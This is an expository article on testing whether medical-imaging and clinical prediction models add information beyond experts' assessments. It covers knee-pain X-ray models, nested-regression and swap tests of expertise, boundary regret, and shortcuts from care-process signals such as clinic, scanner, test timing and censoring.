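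Patients reported their pain scores at about the time of the X-ray, so a model trained on those scores estimates a present state rather than a future outcome such as death. But the model's score also predicted later pain. Among patients who started with equal pain, those whose model score was one standard deviation worse had 1.5 times the odds of severe pain at later visits. Their Kellgren-Lawrence grades also worsened slightly more. A quirk in how someone filled in one questionnaire would not produce these results.

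Some people may consistently report more pain than others for the same sensation. *Assessment of knee pain from MR imaging using a convolutional Siamese network* (Chang, Felson and colleagues, 2020) avoided this problem by studying people from the same cohort who had frequent pain in only one knee. The network compared MRI scans of each person's painful and pain-free knees. Race, income and reporting habits are the same for both knees, so they cannot explain a difference between them. Later papers give different AUCs for the network, 0.81 in *Emergence of Deep Learning in Knee Osteoarthritis Diagnosis* and 0.85 in *A deep learning method for predicting knee osteoarthritis radiographic progression from MRI*. Either figure is good evidence that images of a knee contain information about its pain, but comparing one person's two knees cannot address differences between racial groups.

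### The researchers' checks

Pierson and colleagues also tested several other explanations for their results. One was that the model had an advantage because it could give any number, while radiologists choose from five grades. They sorted the model's scores into five groups of the same sizes as the grades, and the R² fell only to 0.15. The grouped scores matched the radiologists' grades 49% of the time, so the model was ranking knees differently from the radiologists.

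Part of the model's score was related to pain but not accounted for by the features that radiologists already score, which suggests that the model did more than weigh those features better. All 19 features together accounted for 73% of the variation in its scores, and adjusting for them hardly changed the relationship between score and pain (the coefficient went from 0.94 to 0.95).

The model also did better than radiologists' readings of MRI scans, which were available for 22% of observations. On these, it had an R² of 0.20 for pain, versus 0.14 for the MRI readings, and it accounted for 52% of the racial gap, versus 2%. This is surprising, because MRI shows cartilage and other soft tissue that X-rays do not. The researchers condensed the readings into ten yes-or-no variables, which may have discarded useful detail. But such a large difference makes it more plausible that the model was using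 something other than joint damage.

To look for signals from outside the joint, the researchers covered one part of an image at a time and recorded how much the prediction changed. In the example they published, the area in and around the joint mattered most. They also adjusted for weight, age, sex, recruitment site, past injuries and other characteristics, which lowered the coefficient from 0.94 to 0.77. The model's link with pain therefore depended partly, but not mostly, on these characteristics.

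Finally, they trained the model on four of the five recruitment sites and tested it on the fifth, repeating this for each site. The model's average R² was 0.13, still above the 0.10 for the radiologists' grade. Its score accounted for 31% of the racial gap on average, compared with 7% for the grade. A model that relied entirely on features specific to one clinic's equipment would not have predicted pain at a new site. But all five sites followed the same study protocol, and the researchers say their findings still need testing in independent populations.

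### A simulated change in who qualifies for surgery

Black patients in the data had 0.78 times the odds of knee surgery and 2.17 times the odds of opioid use. Pierson and colleagues simulated a different way of selecting patients for surgery. Under the existing approach, a knee was potentially eligible for replacement if it had severe pain and a Kellgren-Lawrence grade of 3 or 4. In the simulation, they used the model's score instead of the grade and set the cut-off so that the same number of knees counted as severely damaged.

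The share of Black patients' knees that were eligible doubled, from 11% to 22%. The share that were severely painful but ineligible fell from 51% to 40%. The eligible share rose less in the other groups, from 10% to 13% for lower-income patients and from 9% to 14% for those without degrees. Because the number of knees classed as severely damaged was fixed, each knee that moved into that category displaced another.

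The researchers call this analysis speculative. They could not observe how surgeons made decisions, and they did not test whether using the score would improve patients' outcomes. Replacing a knee relieves pain by removing damaged tissue, so if a high score partly reflects something other than that damage, surgery may help less than the score suggests. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* presents the study as a new kind of project, designed to remedy a health disparity, but whether it could do so depends on how patients fare after treatment.

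### A near-replication and the search for the signal

Hill, Byrum and colleagues (2023), in *An Algorithmic Approach to Understanding Osteoarthritic Knee Pain*, trained another ResNet-18 on the same cohort and reached an R² of 0.14. Their network received a single knee, cropped closely and reduced to 224 by 224 pixels, while Pierson's received both knees at 1,024 by 1,024. They trained it on pain scores alone, without radiologist-scored features. The two studies tested different sets of patients, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the model didn't need expert labels or the edges of the image for most of its performance. The study used the same cohort, so it is not the independent test that Pierson and colleagues asked for, and it did not examine the racial gap. The *Emory Knee Radiograph (MRKR) Dataset* (2024), a separate collection of X-rays, might allow such a test.

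Hill and colleagues also report that their model caught 56% of the painful knees graded 0. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a model that flags many knees will catch some painful ones by chance. Their similar model for detecting pain scores below 90 wrongly flagged 39% of the knees that scored higher.

Neither team could identify what its model had detected. In the MRI study by Chang and colleagues, the regions that most influenced the network usually showed effusion-synovitis (excess fluid and inflammation in the joint). A second MRI model, which predicted pain with an AUC of 0.72, probably relied on the same fluid, according to its developers. Fluid is much harder to see on an X-ray, so Pierson's model may have used something else. Obermeyer proposed finding pairs of knees that radiologists grade the same but the model scores differently, then comparing their MRI scans and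 asking doctors how they differ.

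## Testing whether a model knows something the experts do not

The knee-pain model predicted pain better than the radiologists' grade. That alone would not show that it had found anything new, because a model can also gain accuracy by putting the experts' own findings on a better scale. A stricter test compares patients who received the same assessment from the experts. If those the model scores higher still have the outcome more often, its predictions contain information that the experts' assessments lack.

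### The definition and a small example

Call the outcome Y, the expert's assessment E and the model's prediction M. The model adds no information if

P(Y | E, M) = P(Y | E)

If the model's prediction adds no information to the expert's assessment, then once we know the assessment, learning the prediction does not change the probability of the outcome. Statisticians call this conditional independence and write it Y ⊥ M | E, where Y is the outcome, M is the model's prediction and E is the expert's assessment. Vickers, Cronin and Begg (2011) ask the same question about new medical tests in *One statistical test is sufficient for assessing new predictive markers*, with established predictors in place of the expert's assessment.

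Suppose an expert grades 400 patients as mild or severe, a model flags some of them, and researchers later record who had the outcome. The patients in each grade can then be sorted into a two-by-two table by whether the model flagged them and whether they had the outcome.

| Expert's grade | Model | Had the outcome | Did not | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | Flagged | 10 | 30 | 25% |
| Mild | Not flagged | 16 | 144 | 10% |
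| Severe | Flagged | 60 | 60 | 50% |
| Severe | Not flagged | 20 | 60 | 25% |

Within each grade, flagged patients have the outcome at least twice as often as unflagged patients, and their odds of it are three times as high. The model therefore adds information beyond the grade. A flagged patient graded mild has the same risk as an unflagged patient graded severe.

Ignoring the expert's grades can give the wrong answer. If a model flagged 20% of the mild patients and 60% of the severe ones at random, it would flag as many patients in each grade as this model does. About 33% of its flagged patients would have the outcome, compared with 22% of the rest, but only because it flagged more of the patients the expert had already graded as severe. Within each grade, flagged and unflagged patients would have the outcome at about the same rate.

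### Regressions, log-loss and AUC

Separate tables become impractical when there are many grades or the model gives a continuous score. Researchers then usually fit two regressions:

log odds of Y = a + bE

log odds of Y = a + bE + cM

The regressions are nested, since the first is the second with c fixed at zero, so a likelihood-ratio test can compare them. The test statistic is twice the difference between the logarithms of the probabilities that the two regressions give the observed outcomes. If the model adds nothing, the statistic exceeds 3.84 in only about 5% of datasets. In the example, the logarithms are −211.9 and −202.7, so the statistic is 18.4, a value that would be reached by chance in about 2 of 100,000 datasets. When Pierson and colleagues put both knee scores into one regression, the model's score remained significant and the radiologists' grade did not.

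Log-loss measures the same improvement per patient. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the regression gave to each patient's actual outcome, averaged over all patients. Adding the model's flag lowers the average for the 400 patients from 0.530 to 0.507. An extra variable, even a useless one, can never worsen log-loss on the data used to fit the regression, but it can on held-out data, so a fall there is better evidence.

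The AUC rises from 0.67 to 0.73. That is easy to interpret, but the usual significance test for such a rise can miss real information. Vickers and colleagues cite a study in which interleukin 6, a marker of inflammation in the blood, significantly predicted heart disease in a regression, although the rise in AUC from 0.773 to 0.783 was not significant. They simulated the problem by applying the standard AUC test to the same data used to fit the regressions. When a marker was useless, the test gave a false positive less than 1% of the time, although it was set to allow 5%. A test this strict also misses more useful markers. In one setting with a modestly useful marker, the AUC test detected it in 10% of simulated datasets, compared with 60% for the likelihood-ratio test.

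Chen, Samuelson and colleagues (2013), in *On the assessment of the added value of new predictive biomarkers*, replied that these simulations misused the AUC test and so did not show a weakness in AUC itself. Either way, the practical advice from Vickers and colleagues still holds. They recommend testing for added information within the regression and using AUC on held-out data to describe its size.

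### Why accuracy does not settle the question

A predictor can be less accurate than another and still add information. In *Auditing for Human Expertise*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) simulated an outcome that depended on two quantities. An algorithm saw only one of them but used it perfectly. An expert saw both but registered only whether each was positive or negative, and made random errors. The expert's average squared error was 2.67, twice the algorithm's 1.33, and the best rescaling reduced it only to 1.92. Yet the expert's predictions contained information about the second quantity, which the algorithm could not supply. Likewise, a model could be less accurate than an expert and still add information the expert lacks.

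Higher accuracy is not enough either. If a doctor states twice the true risk for every patient, a model that simply halves the doctor's figures will have a much smaller error but add no information. Researchers therefore need to recalibrate both predictors to the outcome before comparing them. A model that outperforms the best possible use of the expert's assessment must be adding information, because without new information it could at most match it.

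Two similarly accurate models can also add different amounts to what people already know. In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) had people guess house prices and built two models with average errors of 14.3% and 14.5%. One model used two features that the researchers had disguised so that participants could not interpret them, while the other used only features that participants understood. Optimal use of the predictions from the model with the disguised features could have cut the error in people's guesses by a further 4.6 percentage points, compared with 2.0 for the other model.

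Guo and colleagues applied the same method to chest X-rays, using blood tests for heart strain and heart-muscle damage as the reference standard. Each of their five models added information to the radiologists' written reports, and vice versa.

### Swapping experts' decisions

Alur and colleagues designed a test called ExpertTest to find out whether experts use information that an algorithm lacks. Its null hypothesis is that the outcome is independent of the expert's prediction once we know the data available to the algorithm. The procedure has five steps:

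1. Find pairs of patients who are as similar as possible in the recorded data.
2. Calculate the experts' loss on these patients, for example the share of decisions that turned out wrong.
3. For each pair, toss a coin. On heads, swap the experts' two decisions but leave the outcomes in place. Then recalculate the loss.
4. Repeat the third step many times, starting from the real data each time.
5. Count how often the swapped decisions did better than the real ones, with a coin toss to settle ties. That share is the p-value.

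If experts use only the recorded data, two patients with identical data were equally likely to receive either decision, so swapping their decisions will help about as often as it hurts. If the real decisions nearly always do better than the swapped ones, the experts must have used information outside the recorded data to tell the patients apart.

Alur and colleagues tried this on 3,617 patients who came to three American emergency departments with bleeding in the digestive tract, where doctors had to decide whom to admit. A standard formula, the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, estimates the risk from nine items such as blood pressure, pulse and haemoglobin, and guidelines allow patients who score 0 or 1 to go home. The researchers counted an admission as correct if the patient needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and was readmitted with bleeding within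 30 days.

| Rule | Admitted | Correct decisions | Patients with the outcome who were admitted | Patients without it who were sent home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' decisions | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Score above 0 | 88% | 53% | 99% | 19% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The score can easily beat the doctors on the share of correct decisions, but only at cut-offs that miss more of the patients in danger than the doctors did. The two are about equal at the cut-off that catches as many of these patients as the doctors did.

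ExpertTest gave a clearer result. It used 1,000 pairs of patients who were identical on all nine items. In 956 pairs, swapping the two patients' decisions made no difference because both had the same decision or the same outcome. In the other 44, doctors had admitted one patient and sent the other home, and only one of the two had the outcome. The doctors had admitted the patient with the outcome in 42 of those 44 pairs, and none of the 1,000 rounds of swapping did as well.

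We can check the p-value by hand when there are few informative pairs. Among the 100 closest pairs, five swaps would have increased the doctors' errors and one would have reduced them. Deciding each of these six swaps by coin toss gives 64 possible results. One leaves the doctors with fewer errors than they really made, and six leave the number unchanged. Counting ties as half gives (1 + 3)/64, or 0.0625, which is close to the 0.061 the study reported.

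The 42 out of 44 may overstate the doctors' foresight, because admission can affect whether a patient is recorded as having had the outcome. Only patients in hospital can have the urgent procedure. If a doctor arbitrarily admitted one of two identical patients, a specialist might treat that patient while the other's bleeding stopped at home, and the pair would count in the doctor's favour. Alur and colleagues argue that the problem is limited because a different specialist usually decides on the procedure and they could see readmissions, though only within the same hospital system. The result is strong evidence that the doctors' decisions were related to the recorded outcome in ways the nine items don't explain, and somewhat weaker evidence that the doctors foresaw it.

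### When no two patients are alike

The bleeding study could find identical patients because the score reduces each measurement to a few levels. Pairs that are merely similar can produce false alarms, because experts may be responding to small recorded differences between the two patients. Alur and colleagues show that with L pairs, K rounds of swapping and a significance level of α, the chance of a false alarm is at most

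α + 1 − (1 − ε)ᴸ + 1/(K + 1)

Here ε is the difference, in the worst-matched pair, between the fair coin's 50% and the true probability that the two decisions would have fallen the other way round. It is zero if every pair matches exactly. Small mismatches add up over many pairs. If ε is 0.001 and there are 100 pairs, the middle part of the formula adds almost 10 percentage points. In a simulation with 500 cases and three continuous measurements, the researchers forced the test to use all 250 pairs, and it wrongly found expertise every time.

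Exact matching has a different drawback, which is that the groups can be too small to analyze separately. In *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) sorted 2,893 of the bleeding patients into groups that were identical on all nine items. Most of the 669 groups had only a few people, so they could show that doctors added information on average, but not for which patients. They then grouped patients by total score. This reverses the comparison within one grade, because it holds the score fixed and tests whether the doctors' decisions predict the outcome. At most scores, they still did.

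Two X-rays are never identical, so imaging needs another way to form groups. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, group patients whom a chosen set of algorithms cannot usefully tell apart. Within such a group, the covariance between any of the algorithms' predictions and the outcome is at most a small number α. If the expert's prediction Ŷ still varies with the outcome there, it contains something the algorithms lack. The researchers prove that a simple regression on Ŷ within the group then has a squared error lower than that of any algorithm in the set by at least

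4 Cov(Y, Ŷ)² − 2α

Such a regression reduces the squared error by Cov(Y, Ŷ)² divided by the variance of Ŷ. Because Ŷ lies between 0 and 1, its variance is at most 1/4, so the reduction is at least 4 Cov(Y, Ŷ)².

They tested the idea on 500 chest X-rays, with eight algorithms and three radiologists looking for a partly or fully collapsed lung. Overall, the radiologists did no better than the algorithms. But in a group of 148 patients whom all eight algorithms flagged, the radiologists' readings correlated more closely with the reference standard than any algorithm's.

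That advantage is smaller than it sounds. The published rates imply that 106 of the 148 patients had the condition, so flagging everyone gave the right answer 106 times. Two of the radiologists were right 107 times and the third 97 times. But the radiologists could partly separate patients whom the algorithms had treated alike. The first radiologist judged 35 of the patients to be clear, and 51% of them were, compared with 28% of all 148. The algorithms' probabilities might also have separated some of these patients, but the comparison used only their yes-or-no answers. And the reference standard was the majority vote of five other radiologists, so the comparison would count a mistake that radiologists tend to share as expertise.

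### What a fair contest needs

Scoring experts' assessments as forecasts puts them at a disadvantage if they were not trying to predict the outcome. An emergency doctor who admits a patient, for example, may be weighing one missed bleed against many unnecessary nights in hospital. A nested regression corrects for part of this by assigning each expert grade the outcome rate among patients who received it. It works best if each grade has its own coefficient, because the change in risk from grade 1 to 2 may differ from the change from 3 to 4. A more direct solution is to ask experts to predict the outcome.

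Experts and models also seldom have the same information. The bleeding score does not include whether a patient takes blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely, but a doctor can ask. So when doctors add information to the score, they may have better data rather than better judgment, and a new question on the form might capture some of that data.

Gaps in the records can also favour the model. A radiologist may notice frailty or an old fracture and leave it out of a report about pneumonia. Studies that predict death from chest X-rays often adjust their hazard ratios for the findings radiologists recorded, but they cannot adjust for what radiologists saw and left out. A model can therefore add information to the experts' records without detecting anything that experts cannot see.

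Random error in the experts' assessments has a similar effect. *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) illustrates this with ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools, which both rise in hot weather. Adjusting for the actual temperature removes the link between them, but when the adjustment used people's rough ratings of the heat, ice cream sales still appeared to help predict the deaths in 92% of simulated datasets. Larger samples make such errors more common, because even a small leftover association becomes detectable. *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors* (Zoh, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) confirms that this leftover association grows as the adjusting variable becomes less reliable.

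One radiologist's grade is a rough measure of joint damage. A model that measured the same damage more consistently would add real predictive information to that grade, even if it hadn't found any sign unknown to radiologists. Researchers can reduce this problem by averaging several readings of each image and by adjusting for detailed findings as well as the overall grade.

### Information that changes no decision

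Even genuine added information may make no practical difference. If a scan lowers a patient's risk of a dangerous bleed from 60% to 40%, and doctors admit anyone above 5%, the patient stays in hospital either way. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, propose a measure of what an expert's opinion is worth to someone who already has a model's prediction. They call it boundary regret:

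boundary regret = V(b′) − R(a, b′)

Here a is the action that looks best from the model's prediction alone, and b′ is the probability updated on the expert's opinion. R(a, b′) is the average reward for sticking with a at that probability, and V(b′) is the average reward for the best available action. The boundary regret is zero if a is still the best action. Shah and colleagues prove that the average boundary regret over the opinions the expert might give equals the value of consulting the expert.

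Suppose a model estimates a patient's risk of a disease at 30%, and the choice is whether to treat. A radiologist's reading has a 40% chance of being positive, which would raise the risk to 60%, and a 60% chance of being negative, which would lower it to 10%. Wrong decisions earn no reward, so the value of the reading depends on the rewards for correct ones.

| Reward for treating a sick patient | Reward for not treating a healthy one | Treat if risk is above | Best action at 30% | Reading that changes it | Average boundary regret |
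|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | Do not treat | Positive | 0.08 |
| 5 | 1 | 1/6 | Treat | Negative | 0.24 |
| 1 | 5 | 5/6 | Do not treat | None | 0 |

With equal rewards, after a positive reading, treatment is worth 0.6 and no treatment is worth 0.4. Sticking with the original choice of no treatment would then lose 0.2. Positive readings occur 40% of the time, so the average loss is 0.08. In the last row, the same reading is worth nothing because even a 60% risk does not justify treatment.

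Shah and colleagues used the same three sets of rewards in an experiment with 500 chest X-rays. They paired a model with each of five radiologists on each of five conditions, giving 25 combinations. Adding a radiologist's reading to the model's prediction reduced log-loss by 0.387 on average, about 17 times the reduction in the 400-patient example. With equal rewards, the X-rays on which a reading improved the prediction most also tended to have higher boundary regret (average rank correlation 0.48). With a treatment threshold of 5/6, 18 of the 25 combinations had no boundary regret on any X-ray. Even among the tenth of X-rays on which the model and the radiologist disagreed most, 97.4% had no boundary regret.

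This matters when radiologists have time to review only some of the images. When rewards were equal and radiologists reviewed 10% of cases, choosing those cases by expected boundary regret raised the average reward by 0.088, compared with 0.046 for choosing the cases where a radiologist was likely to improve the prediction most. With the 5/6 threshold, no practical method gained more than about 0.003. The measure depends on well-calibrated probabilities. In simulations with deliberately distorted probabilities, 23% to 51% of the cases with no boundary regret appeared to have some in some settings.

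People also have to act on the information. Guo and colleagues reanalysed a test in which people tried to spot faked videos. An AI's predictions contained about 65% of the achievable value, and people's unaided judgments contained about 15%. People who could see the AI's predictions reached only about 30%.

The chest X-ray experiment had no patient outcomes. For each radiologist, Shah and colleagues treated a condition as present if at least three of the other four saw it on the same image. The 0.387 therefore measures how well one radiologist's reading helps predict the others' votes, including any mistakes they share. The mathematics of boundary regret holds for any reference standard, but the experiment cannot show how often a radiologist's opinion would have led to a better decision for the patient.

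## Models that read the care process instead of the disease

A model can add information to the experts' assessments without detecting anything about the disease. Images and records also reflect how staff gave care, including the scanner, ward and year, and the tests a doctor ordered. These details can predict outcomes because hospitals handle sick and healthy patients differently.

### Beer and beans in knee X-rays

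Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling trained a network to predict from X-rays whether patients avoided refried beans or beer, a deliberately absurd example they published in *Scientific Reports* in 2024. The X-rays came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, the source of the knee-pain data, and the network was the same type, a ResNet-18. The labels were the patients' own answers to diet surveys. According to Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability*, the AUC was 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer.

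A knee joint does not show what a patient drinks, so the networks relied on other differences between the images, including the X-ray machine and the clinic. Hill told Ocean State Media, in *Dartmouth Study Shows AI Could Be 'Double-Edged Sword' in Medical Research*, that the central mistake was presuming that such a prediction must come from the patient's physiology. *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis* (Koback, Hill and colleagues, 2024) found that a ResNet-18 could identify the clinic an X-ray came from with over 95% accuracy, and that patients' characteristics and outcomes differed significantly between clinics.

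A network can get a respectable AUC from those two facts alone. Suppose two clinics each X-ray 100 people, and 60 people at the first and 30 at the second avoid beans. A network that recognises only the clinic gives everyone at the first clinic the higher score. Its AUC is 0.65, although it cannot tell apart any two patients at the same clinic.

The networks could also predict the year an X-ray was taken, and the year can work in the same way if a clinic changes its equipment and later sees a different mix of people. Removing the differences between sites or manufacturers helped little because, as Hill put it in Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, a model prevented from learning one cue "will instead learn another it previously ignored".

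### The knee-pain result in light of the beer study

Hill, Koback and Schilling noted that a network that can learn these cues does not necessarily use them when trained for another task. But the pain scores also came from questionnaires, and the images came from the same clinics, so any cue that predicted beer drinking was also available to the pain model.

Pierson and colleagues' best check on whether their model relied on recognising the clinic was to train on four clinics and test on the fifth. Differences between clinics cannot improve predictions within a single clinic. The average R² was 0.13, compared with 0.14 for the original model when averaged over clinics in the same way. Recognising the clinic therefore contributed little to predicting pain. It may have contributed more to explaining the racial gap in pain, since the model accounted for less of the gap in this test (31%) than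 in the main analysis (43%). Some of that drop may come from averaging over clinics, because the radiologists' grade also accounted for slightly less of the gap.

The adjustment for recruitment site, study visit and patients' characteristics, including drinking, addresses another part of the worry. Together, these variables explained only 32% of the variation in the model's scores. But they did not include the X-ray machine or the calendar year, and a clinic can replace a machine or change its settings during a study.

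The other checks are weaker. The one published heat map highlighted the joint, which is evidence that the network does not rely on labels in the corner of the image. It cannot rule out that the network uses differences in contrast or sharpness, which affect the joint too. *Mask of Truth*, a study of networks tested on partly hidden medical images, notes that a model reading photographs of the eye could focus on the correct region and still use the wrong feature. The score's prediction of later pain is also weak evidence, because a patient's clinic, sex and build usually stay the same between visits.

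Comparing a person's two knees in the same X-ray would remove nearly all these signals, since the clinic, machine, date and patient are identical. Chang and colleagues did this with MRI and could still tell which knee hurt. Pierson and colleagues' paper does not report the same comparison for X-rays. The checks it does report make it unlikely that differences between clinics produced the main result, but they are weaker evidence that the model detected joint damage.

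### The timing of laboratory tests

The beer prediction is plainly absurd, but care-process signals are harder to notice when a model predicts death, because how doctors treat a patient depends on how ill they think the patient is.

Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, measured this effect in 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. For each of 272 common laboratory tests, they compared how well the test's result and its timing predicted who would be alive about three years later. Timing meant the hour, the day of the week and, where there was an earlier test of the same kind, the time since then. Both predictions also used age, sex and race. For 174 tests, timing or results improved on predictions from age, sex and race alone, and timing was the better predictor for 118 of those tests (68%).

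For example, 85.4% of patients with a normal white blood cell count at 4 a.m. survived, compared with 93.0% of those with an abnormally low count at 4 p.m. and 91.4% of those with a high count at 4 p.m. Few people have blood taken at 4 a.m. unless a doctor is worried about them. Similarly, 78.9% of patients with a normal count survived if their previous test was less than a day earlier, while more than 95% of those with an abnormal count survived if their previous test was at least a year earlier.

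Even whether a doctor had ordered a test predicted patients' survival for 233 of the 272 tests. For 22 of these, patients who had the test ordered were more likely to survive, as with cholesterol tests, which doctors often order at routine check-ups. The amount of data in a record also indicates how sick a patient is. *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) found that surgical patients in a much sicker category had about five times as many days with laboratory results as the healthiest patients.

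Agniel and colleagues argue that the timing of a test carries real information, because ordering one at 4 a.m. reflects the doctor's experience, intuition and examination of the patient, which the record may not otherwise contain. A model that uses this timing is therefore partly copying an expert. It could add information to the laboratory result or a radiologist's report without giving the doctor who ordered the test anything new.

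The 68% does not measure how much a working hospital model depends on timing. Agniel and colleagues deliberately used simple models with one kind of test at a time, and a model that also had diagnoses and prescriptions might gain less from knowing when a test was done. Some blood values also vary naturally over the day, so the hour of a test can contain a little biological information.

### A hip-fracture model that lost its skill

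A laboratory record lists the time of a test and its result separately, so researchers can compare them. An X-ray mixes information about the care process and the disease in the same pixels. In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (2019), Badgeley, Zech and colleagues separated the two by choosing which patients to compare.

The researchers used 23,557 hip X-rays from the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York, with expert labels that software extracted from radiologists' notes. A model using only the image detected fractures with an AUC of 0.78. From the same images, they could also identify the scanner model almost perfectly (AUC 1.00) and predict whether a doctor had marked the order as a priority (AUC 0.79).

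They then built test sets that paired each of the 207 X-rays showing a fracture with one fracture-free X-ray. As they matched the fracture-free X-rays to the fracture cases in more ways, the model's performance fell sharply.

| How the researchers chose fracture-free X-rays | AUC |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Similar age and sex | 0.76 |
| Also similar body mass index, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
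| Also similar scanner, department, order priority and other hospital variables | 0.52 |

The last result is indistinguishable from guessing (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.58). Matching on age and sex alone, a common precaution, would not have revealed the problem.

The hospital variables alone predicted fractures with an AUC of 0.89, better than the image alone, and adding the image did not improve the prediction. But when the researchers combined hospital variables with patients' characteristics, adding the image raised the AUC from 0.87 to 0.91, so the image may have contained information that the recorded variables did not.

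A hip-fracture model developed by another team in Adelaide passed the same kind of test, with an AUC of 0.99 on both random and matched patients, although Badgeley and colleagues had fewer variables to match on. The Adelaide model first located the hip joint and then analyzed it at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. The New York model received the whole X-ray shrunk to 299 by 299 pixels, and its training set contained only 572 X-rays with fractures. This suggests that a model is more likely to depend on the care process when it has too little detail, or too few cases, to learn the disease itself.

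### Why an outcome label does not prevent this

Replacing the radiologists' labels with patient outcomes would not have solved the problem, because staff often bring a portable scanner to patients who are too ill to go to the X-ray department. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026) similarly notes that an X-ray taken lying down can indicate a sicker patient.

Suppose a hospital X-rays 200 patients in bed with a portable scanner and 800 in the radiology department, and 30% of the first group and 5% of the second die within a year. A model that detects only whether the portable scanner was used has an AUC of 0.72 for predicting death. Patients it labels high-risk die at six times the rate of the others. Its predicted risks can also be accurate, at 30% and 5%.

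The recorded deaths are accurate labels, and the shortcut does predict them, so testing the model on new patients from the same hospital would confirm the result. The model would probably also pass a test of whether it adds information to the radiologist's list of lung findings, because that list doesn't record how ill the patient looked in bed. Treatment can also change the outcome, but the shortcut works even if it doesn't.

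Relying on the score causes harm. If the hospital starts X-raying all patients on a ward in their beds to limit the spread of an infection, the model will put healthy patients in the high-risk group. Doctors learn nothing new from the score, since they can already see that the patient is in bed, and researchers get no new sign of disease to study.

Some uses need only an accurate prediction. Schilling's example was credit-card fraud, where a bank can block a suspicious payment without knowing why the model flagged it. Agniel and colleagues suggest that insurers could use care-process signals to forecast costs. Those forecasts should stay accurate as long as hospitals keep working in the same way.

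### When the date of an image predicts the label

The use of a portable scanner at least indicates real illness, but the date of an image can predict an outcome label even when it is unrelated to anyone's risk. *Pitfalls of Administrative Censoring in Survival Models with Time-Indexed Inputs* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with mammograms.

The problem arises from censoring, meaning that follow-up ends before researchers know whether a patient will have the event. The researchers had 25,511 breast examinations from January 2013 to August 2020, and the first version of their outcome data also ended in August 2020. A woman could count as cancer-free for five years only if she was examined before August 2015. But a cancer counted whenever it appeared, so a woman examined in 2018 and diagnosed in 2019 entered the test as a case. Every examination after August 2015 in the five-year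 test therefore came from a woman diagnosed with cancer.

The examination date alone, with later examinations ranked as riskier, predicted cancer within five years with an AUC of 0.96. A network can estimate the date from the image, as the beer study also found. The researchers' cancer model, which received only images, had a five-year AUC of 0.86. When they extended the outcome data to August 2025 and trained the same type of network again, its AUC was 0.68, and the AUC for the date alone fell to 0.55.

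In simulations where the input had no relation to the true risk, models still reached an AUC of about 0.74 at five years. Extending follow-up removed this spurious performance. Reweighting, a standard correction for censoring, hardly reduced it, because the data included no recent patients known to have stayed healthy for five years, and reweighting cannot add them. Excluding recent patients worked only in the simpler simulation. When doctors could confirm that a patient was event-free only at a later visit, as in screening, excluding them reduced the AUC from 0.81 to 0.63, still well above chance.

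Xu, Dai and colleagues also propose checking a trained model by taking pairs of patients with the same recorded outcome and similar follow-up times, and counting how often the later image gets the higher predicted risk. If the date has no influence, this should happen about half the time. It happened 58% of the time with the original mammography data and 49% after the extension. A high figure suggests a problem but doesn't prove one, because the disease may have become more common. The knee-pain study does not have this problem, because patients reported their pain at about the time of the X-ray.

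### Detecting care-process signals

The simplest check is to leave out the image and see how well the process variables predict the outcome alone. In the hip study, this gave 0.89 and showed at once that an AUC of 0.78 was no evidence of skill at finding fractures. Researchers can then extend the regression for added information:

log odds of Y = a + bE + dC + cM

Here Y is the outcome, E the experts' assessment, C the recorded process variables and M the model's score. If M still improves the prediction on held-out data, it adds information that is not in the experts' assessment or the recorded care process. The check cannot account for variables that nobody recorded. A rough record such as "inpatient" also accounts for only part of the care process, as the rough ratings of heat accounted for only part of the heat in the ice cream example.

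Matching has the same limitation and also discards data. It shrank the hip study's test set from 5,970 X-rays to 411. For outcomes such as death, matching can also be too strict. Patients on the same ward with the same scanner tend to be about equally ill, so even a model that measures illness directly will rank them less accurately. A score that holds up after matching, like the Adelaide model's, is therefore easier to interpret than one that falls.

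Testing within one clinic or on one machine removes every difference between clinics or machines, including those nobody recorded. In the bean example, the AUC would fall from 0.65 to 0.5. But one hospital may have both portable and fixed scanners, so testing within that hospital can fail to remove the most important signal. Splitting the data further, by machine and ward, may leave too few deaths in each group to measure the model's performance.

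Testing a model at a new hospital shows whether it relies on cues peculiar to the original one, such as a particular machine's image quality, but not whether it relies on practices that hospitals share. If hospitals everywhere X-ray their sickest patients in bed, the portable-scanner model will do well at all of them. A drop in performance also doesn't prove that the model relied on local cues, because the new hospital's patients may be harder to tell apart.

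Control outcomes are outcomes that the disease could not plausibly affect. The beer study trained new networks to predict them, which showed that the images contained usable cues. A more direct test is to check whether the finished model's score predicts the control outcome. Researchers who predicted sudden cardiac death from ECGs ran a placebo test for a related purpose. A model that detects the portable scanner might not predict bean eating, so the control has to be linked to the same features of care as the real outcome, but not to the disease.

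Recent methods edit images or examine the network's internal numbers. Cooke and colleagues built a program that adds one finding, such as a lung mass, to a real chest X-ray and leaves the rest largely unchanged. All the existing models they tested on the edited images changed their predictions for other conditions. Even in the model least affected overall, adding a lung mass raised predictions for the other conditions by 20 to 58 percentile points. Some of these changes may have been correct, because radiologists often saw an enlarged heart in edited images that weren't meant to include one. The experiment tested for shortcuts between diseases, so testing for the care process would require editing the traces of the scanner or ward instead.

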